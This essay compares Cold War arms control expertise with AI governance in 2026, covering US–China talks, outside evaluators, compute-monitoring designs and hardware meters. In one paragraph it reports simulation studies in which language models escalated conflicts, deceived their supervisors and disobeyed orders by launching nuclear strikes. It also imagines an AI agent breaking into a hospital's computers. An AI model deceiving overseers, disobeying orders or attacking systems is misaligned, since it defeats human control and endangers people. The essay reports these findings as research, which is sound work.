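Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, wants the United States and China to reach an agreement on AI soon. He accepts that the Soviet Union did not feel ready to negotiate until it had caught up in missiles, but he argues that China should negotiate because it is behind and therefore exposed to an American attack. He proposes that the two countries keep models as capable as Mythos from everyone else, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to do with nuclear weapons.

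The Cold War gives little support to the idea that weakness makes a government want limits. The Soviet Union was far behind in 1946, yet it rejected the Baruch Plan, which Boudreaux and colleagues say it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In 1967 Gromyko made a similar complaint about "stability". A country that badly needs protection may still distrust an agreement designed by its stronger rival. Ferguson's proposal is better than Baruch's in one respect, because China would be inside the club. But when he wrote, China had no such model, so a freeze would have kept it behind.

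A lead in AI may close faster than the American lead in nuclear weapons did. The Soviet Union took more than twenty years to go from having no bomb to rough equality in long-range missiles. If Anthropic's estimate is right, Chinese companies could match Mythos by the end of 2027. The American and Chinese governments might then find it easier to agree about models of that kind, though American companies may have built something better by then.

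### AI systems as experts

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI might soon do some of the experts' own work. Fujimoto and Benz suggest AI models could take part in international expert communities and help find agreements that rivals would accept. Ferguson says AI already writes sophisticated history articles very quickly, and that one forecasting system seems to match the best human forecasters. If so, a government might not need ten years to assemble the analysts it wants.

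Simulations give reason to doubt language models' advice. Fujimoto and Benz themselves describe a 2024 experiment in which five models played the leaders of simulated countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found that some deceived their supervisors or disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes. Simulations may exaggerate what a model would do in an office where people check its work, but those people would still be needed.

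AI is likely to help most with calculations like those in the bomber-base study. It seems less likely to replace what Jack Ruina did in India when he argued against missile defence to Soviet scientists. He had worked on such defences, and the Soviets had years of meetings to decide whether he was sincere. Beijing would have good reason to be suspicious of the same argument from an American company's model. This favours training people to judge analyses and win the confidence of a rival's experts, rather than mainly to calculate.

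### How much time there is

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by more than twenty years. The AI Futures Project's dates fall around 2028 to 2030 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, April 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). The institute set a demanding standard, requiring the AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasters therefore disagree partly about what counts as advanced AI, as well as about when it will arrive.

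The table compares these dates, and Toby Ord's median of 2038, with how long similar work took in the Cold War.

| Advanced AI arrives | Years from 2026 | What would fit at Cold War speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 | Training an able newcomer, given a book and a teacher |
| 2030 | 4 | At best, one government's adoption of a new proposal |
| 2038 | 12 | A new proposal, from first draft to agreement between rivals |
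| 2050 | 24 | Two such proposals in succession, and a generation of specialists |

If the earliest dates are right, it is too late to copy RAND. It would be more sensible to teach people who already know diplomacy, law or weapons inspection about AI, as Schelling taught McNaughton about arms control. They would have to work mostly with existing proposals. Frightened governments can move faster than the table implies, as they did in setting up the hotline, but few proposals are as simple.

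If the median expert is right about 2050, there is time to train students and let a theory mature. But funders may lose interest in the meantime, or the specialists' knowledge may go out of date.

Someone can consider several possible dates instead of choosing one. Suppose they think 2029 and 2050 are equally likely. By the method Ord uses for slow projects, a proposal that needs nine years keeps half the value it would otherwise have, while two years of training keeps nearly all of its value. The proposal may still be worthwhile if it would be very valuable and few other people are working on it.

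Hatz summarises a 2022 study in which Ord argues against leaving safety work until powerful AI is close, which some people prefer because researchers will then know what they are dealing with. Ord's argument draws on the Manhattan Project, whose secrets Soviet spies obtained despite the security at Los Alamos. Ord expects ideas about AI to leak at a similar rate, so the leading team would have rivals close behind it and very little time to stop and work on safety. This is a good reason to prepare early, whichever forecast is right.

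### "Safety" and "stability"

In August 2026 Matias applied Benjamin Wilson's criticism of "stability" to AI, suggesting that "safety" and "alignment" might be today's concepts that "conceal more than they clarify". A company that defines safety can also influence what the public and the government demand of it. Matias wonders whether some of the well-funded people who warn of future catastrophes are trying to recreate the job security of the military-industrial complex. He would rather have independent evaluators in stable jobs test the AI that people already use, though he admits that this is also an argument about who gets paid.

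Ferguson is similarly suspicious of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 50 organisations access to Mythos. Anthropic presented this as a precaution, but Ferguson calls it a threat to the company's rivals because it showed major customers how powerful the model was. He has no direct evidence of that motive, and a precaution can be both sensible and profitable. This is the difficulty Matias describes, because outsiders cannot easily tell which reason came first.

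The best reply is that independence alone achieves little. Zaidi and Dafoe found that the atomic scientists of 1946 responded poorly to events largely because they were far from the decision-makers. They were unhappy when Truman put Baruch in charge of the negotiations, but they had not seen it coming and had no effective response. Shaw and colleagues want experts to work with AI companies early for much the same reason. An evaluator who first sees a model after its release can only report on decisions the company has already made.

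A vague word can also be useful. Arms controllers used "stability" to argue against city defences that the Joint Chiefs wanted and contractors would have been paid to build. A fair test of a company's idea of safety is whether it has ever stopped the company from doing something profitable. Matias is right that access gives experts a reason to be polite, and several leading AI companies have endorsed the meetings that Shaw and colleagues run. Experts who take part should at least say publicly who pays them, as Bethe should have done in 1968.

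## AI governance expertise in 2026 beside the Cold War cases

By 1963 the United States had different bodies for different kinds of expert work. RAND produced long studies, for example, and the arms control agency drafted treaties. In 2026 people do most of these jobs for AI, but some of the experts can work only while a company gives them access, and one important job has no official equivalent.

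| Job | Cold War example | Counterpart for AI | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term research | RAND, Harvard and MIT | RAND and university centres | Filled, but short of engineers |
| Technical advice inside government | Killian's committee | British and American AI institutes | Filled for testing models, thin for treaties |
| Outside experts with access | JASON | METR and other evaluators | Thin |
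| Routes into office | Kennedy's appointments | Fellowships | Filled at junior level |
| Research on detecting violations | Vela | Designs for monitoring chips and data centres | Thin |
| Unofficial dialogue | Pugwash and Doty's group | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Filled, with unknown influence |
| Official dialogue | SALT I and the hotline | US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | Just begun |
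| Joint technical study by rivals | Conference of Experts, 1958 | None | Missing |

### Researchers and government testers

RAND is again studying how rivals could check on each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to monitor large AI projects, and three of its five authors worked at RAND. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a university centre, brought more than 100 people from think tanks, governments, weapons laboratories and AI companies to Asilomar, California, in April 2026. Shaw and colleagues report that the organisers then published seven principles, and that a second conference will follow in April 2027 with a United Nations institute and a Berkeley laboratory as partners.

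This research has a gap in technical expertise, as did Bethe's 1958 panel on the test ban, which had no seismologist. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) complains that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists write nearly all the work on controlling AI through its chips. Ansari says they mention meters and "kill switches" without asking whether anyone could build them, while the engineers who study chip security rarely write about governance. Ansari works in a computing department and may be a little hard on the other disciplines, since Baker and colleagues, for instance, go into considerable engineering detail.

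Inside government, the main British body is the AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models before release, but only by agreement with the developers. The United States set up its own institute at about the same time, within its technical standards agency, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its institute, whereas Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one in 2024.

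Killian's committee advised a government that owned every American nuclear weapon, while these institutes advise governments that have to ask companies what they are building. An executive order of October 2023 required American developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. According to Ansari, the EU, Britain and the United States all lack an independent technical way to check the amount of computation a developer reports.

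Unlike the arms control agency in 1962, neither institute has the job of drafting treaties. An institute busy testing each new model is unlikely to spend weeks on a draft treaty that may never be needed.

### Outsiders in the laboratories

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own and whether those systems might be dangerous. Like JASON's members, its staff are outsiders who can see things the public can't. But the government gave JASON's members their clearances, while METR sees what each company agrees to show it.

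That may change. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. How useful this is will depend on terms like those JASON fought over. When DARPA dropped JASON, another Pentagon office took over the contract, but an evaluator dismissed by Anthropic cannot study its unreleased models anywhere else. Evaluators will also need to know whom they may tell about their findings, because a confidentiality agreement with a company could silence them as secrecy silenced JASON's members over Vietnam.

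AI specialists can now enter government through organised routes that Nitze and McNaughton did not have. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, for example, places them in congressional offices and federal agencies for a year or two. Its fellows mostly advise the people in charge, whereas Kennedy put Hitch in control of the Pentagon's budget. Governments also compete for staff with AI companies, which can usually pay more.

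### Who pays

RAND's early critics could point to its funding from the Air Force. Critics of AI governance experts are more likely to point to funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in 2023 that the foundation had given RAND more than $15 million that year and also funded Horizon's fellows.

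One foundation can support both the researchers who propose a policy and the advisers who explain it to Congress. If it mainly funds people who already worry about catastrophes, officials may hear the same view from several sources and mistake it for independent agreement, even if the foundation doesn't tell anyone what to write.

The funder's stake in Anthropic is a weaker reason for suspicion than it seems, because Baker and colleagues propose monitoring projects that use thousands of chips, which would burden Anthropic and its largest competitors but not small companies. Strict rules might still benefit a company that markets itself as careful. As with Bethe's consulting, the funder's interest should be disclosed, but it does not prove the argument wrong.

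METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have let it use their models free of charge. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator that offends a company may still lose access to its next model. The British institute is publicly funded and has the same problem, because its testing also depends on the developers' consent. A legal right of access would probably do more for evaluators' independence than a different source of funds.

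### The nearest counterpart to Vela

Vela funded the seismology that diplomats lacked in 1958. The corresponding problem for AI is finding out what a data centre is doing without learning its owner's secrets. Baker and colleagues consider rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. One rule might require developers to test whether a very large model would help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any danger before releasing it widely.

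Governments would declare what their large data centres were doing. Inspectors would check that each declared model came from the declared training and had the properties its developer claimed. They would also have to check that the declaration was complete. A known data centre might be doing undeclared work, or a government might have a hidden data centre or enough scattered chips to do the same job.

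The six proposed layers approach this in different ways.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make each chip keep a protected record of its work | A supplier might have tampered with the chip |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declaration | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate how much work the chips did, while a trusted computer repeats samples of it | Much of the equipment and method does not exist yet |
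| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations privately | Conspirators may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The third layer works rather like an audit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors examine a 90-day period, for a total of 900,000 chip-days. The owner declares 800,000 chip-days of work and says the chips were otherwise idle, but the inspectors estimate 880,000 from the power meters. The undeclared 80,000 chip-days would be enough to run about 890 chips on a secret project for the whole period.

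But if the estimate could be wrong by 5%, the owner could hide the work of about 490 chips within the error. Twenty such data centres could together hide the work of nearly 9,800, easily enough for the kind of project the rules are meant to cover. Baker and colleagues list estimating a job's proper power use among the problems that still need research. Repeating the work is also difficult, because the same AI calculation can give slightly different results on a second run. As with the faint seismic signals of 1958, experts would have to decide how large a discrepancy indicates cheating.

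Using several layers helps if they fail for different reasons. If each of the six layers had an independent 40% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 95%. But a government that can frighten a whistleblower can probably also coach the people whom inspectors interview. If the six layers worked only as well as two independent ones, the chance would fall to 64%.

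Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, are hopeful in the long run. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, and think governments could start on the layers of monitoring that rely on staff with fairly little preparation. They also expect that cheats could get around the hardware-based layers until research has made substantial progress. Monitoring could also leak trade secrets or give too much power to whoever ran it. Even perfect monitoring would show only that a developer had kept a rule, not that staying below some amount of computing or some test score makes a model safe.

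### What engineers could build, and when

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records are ready now, because they already show who uses which chips and for how long. Software that recognises AI training from power and network use is also ready, if nobody is trying to fool it. In one set of experiments, such software was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model.

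Software with a low error rate can still raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare, which is the problem earthquakes posed for the test ban negotiators. Suppose that owners describe 1,000 large computing jobs as weather forecasting or other ordinary science, but ten of the jobs are secretly training AI. Software that misclassifies 5% of each kind would flag nine or ten of the secret jobs and about 50 innocent ones, so inspectors would find a violation in roughly one flagged job out of six. Nobody has systematically tested how accurate the software stays when an owner disguises the training. Ansari also found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

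A meter inside the chip would be harder to evade. One design scatters 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, and each block uses up an allowance as the chip works. Together the blocks would take up at most about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, so their size is no obstacle, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the companies began at the end of 2026, the meters would be in wide use between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

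Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the furthest from ready. Time is also limited. A few companies now make nearly all advanced chips, so governments could require new features by dealing with only those companies, but this becomes harder as more countries learn to make their own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the American processors available to them while China tried to build its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

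Inspectors may not need a tamper-proof meter if tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard that Ansari recommends and international nuclear inspectors use. This standard seems sensible because a government that finds a broken seal can demand an explanation even if it does not know what happened behind it.

The comparison with Vela is weakest on funding, because Vela had plenty. Baker and colleagues list funding among the things still needed, along with pilot projects and attempts by hostile experts to break the designs. They name DARPA, the successor to the agency that ran Vela, as one possible funder. Like seismology just after the Conference of Experts, the field has a reasonable design for a monitoring system but very little experience of running one.

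### Official talks with China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The current series of discussions began in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called the September discussion the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

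The American and Chinese announcements differ slightly. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text also uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text has "AI". The difference in terms could matter if the two governments ever have to define what an agreement covers.

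On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the officials would meet, and the ministry referred the question to the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* In November a report from the Taiwanese newspaper group UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as 27 November. Neither government appears to have since confirmed that the meeting took place.

Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the dialogue, are both responsible for economic policy. This ties AI to tariffs, and a quarrel about trade could easily delay the talks. The two leaders could still get good technical advice, since Gerard Smith was a lawyer and led a strong delegation at SALT I. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation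 and competition* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri similarly argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. The staff of the British and American institutes know a good deal about this, so it would be a natural subject for experts to advise on.

The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline, but the hotline agreement specified the cables, the languages and who paid for what. The sentences announcing the AI channel do not define an incident. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the White House might want to say that nobody had ordered it. A government that *had* ordered the attack would say the same. The message would be more convincing if it included the addresses of the attacking machines and a way to block them, which an attacker would not want to reveal. Specialists have to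 decide beforehand what information to send and which company must supply it.

### Humans and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. Human involvement might not prevent a mistake if, for example, an officer has only ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets.

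Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts at Asilomar also asked in their principles for meaningful human control over the use of these weapons, but their conference met well after the agreement and so could not have influenced it.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. By 1954, RAND's analysts had done that kind of work for bombers, base by base. It is uncertain whether the American government would use such work on AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that AI needed watching, but he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

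### The Chinese experts

The closest equivalent to Pugwash is probably the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Its conveners included Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang heads an AI institute at Tsinghua. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants proposed limits on AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people make weapons of mass destruction. The signatories included Xue Lan, a public policy specialist at Tsinghua who has advised the Chinese government on AI.

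These scientists have an advantage over Millionshchikov's colleagues, who as civilians could not see secret figures on Soviet missiles. Chinese researchers outside the army can train and examine advanced AI models themselves, and Chinese companies publish many of theirs, so the researchers can judge an American claim about such models without asking the army for data. They are likely to know much less about military uses of AI. Liao says the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies.

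It is harder to tell whom they can persuade. Some Chinese institutions bring experts and officials together directly. On 25 August 2026 the Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, held talks in Beijing. About 40 people attended, including officials, academics and business leaders, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). But AI was one subject among several, alongside trade, health care and food security, so the talks were not much like those of Doty's group, which returned to missile defence year after year.

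The US and Chinese governments have not asked their scientists to work out together what each side could detect, as the Americans and Soviets did at the 1958 Conference of Experts. The closest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. China was among the 30 countries that nominated advisers for its first edition, but the report reviews the evidence on risks and does not design a monitoring system. A joint panel could start with some of the problems Baker and colleagues describe, such as how accurately a power meter shows what a data centre is doing. Both sides could test that on a small group of ordinary chips without revealing a model or agreeing to any limits. The 1958 conference agreed on its report in less than two months, although some of the figures had to be revised within a year.
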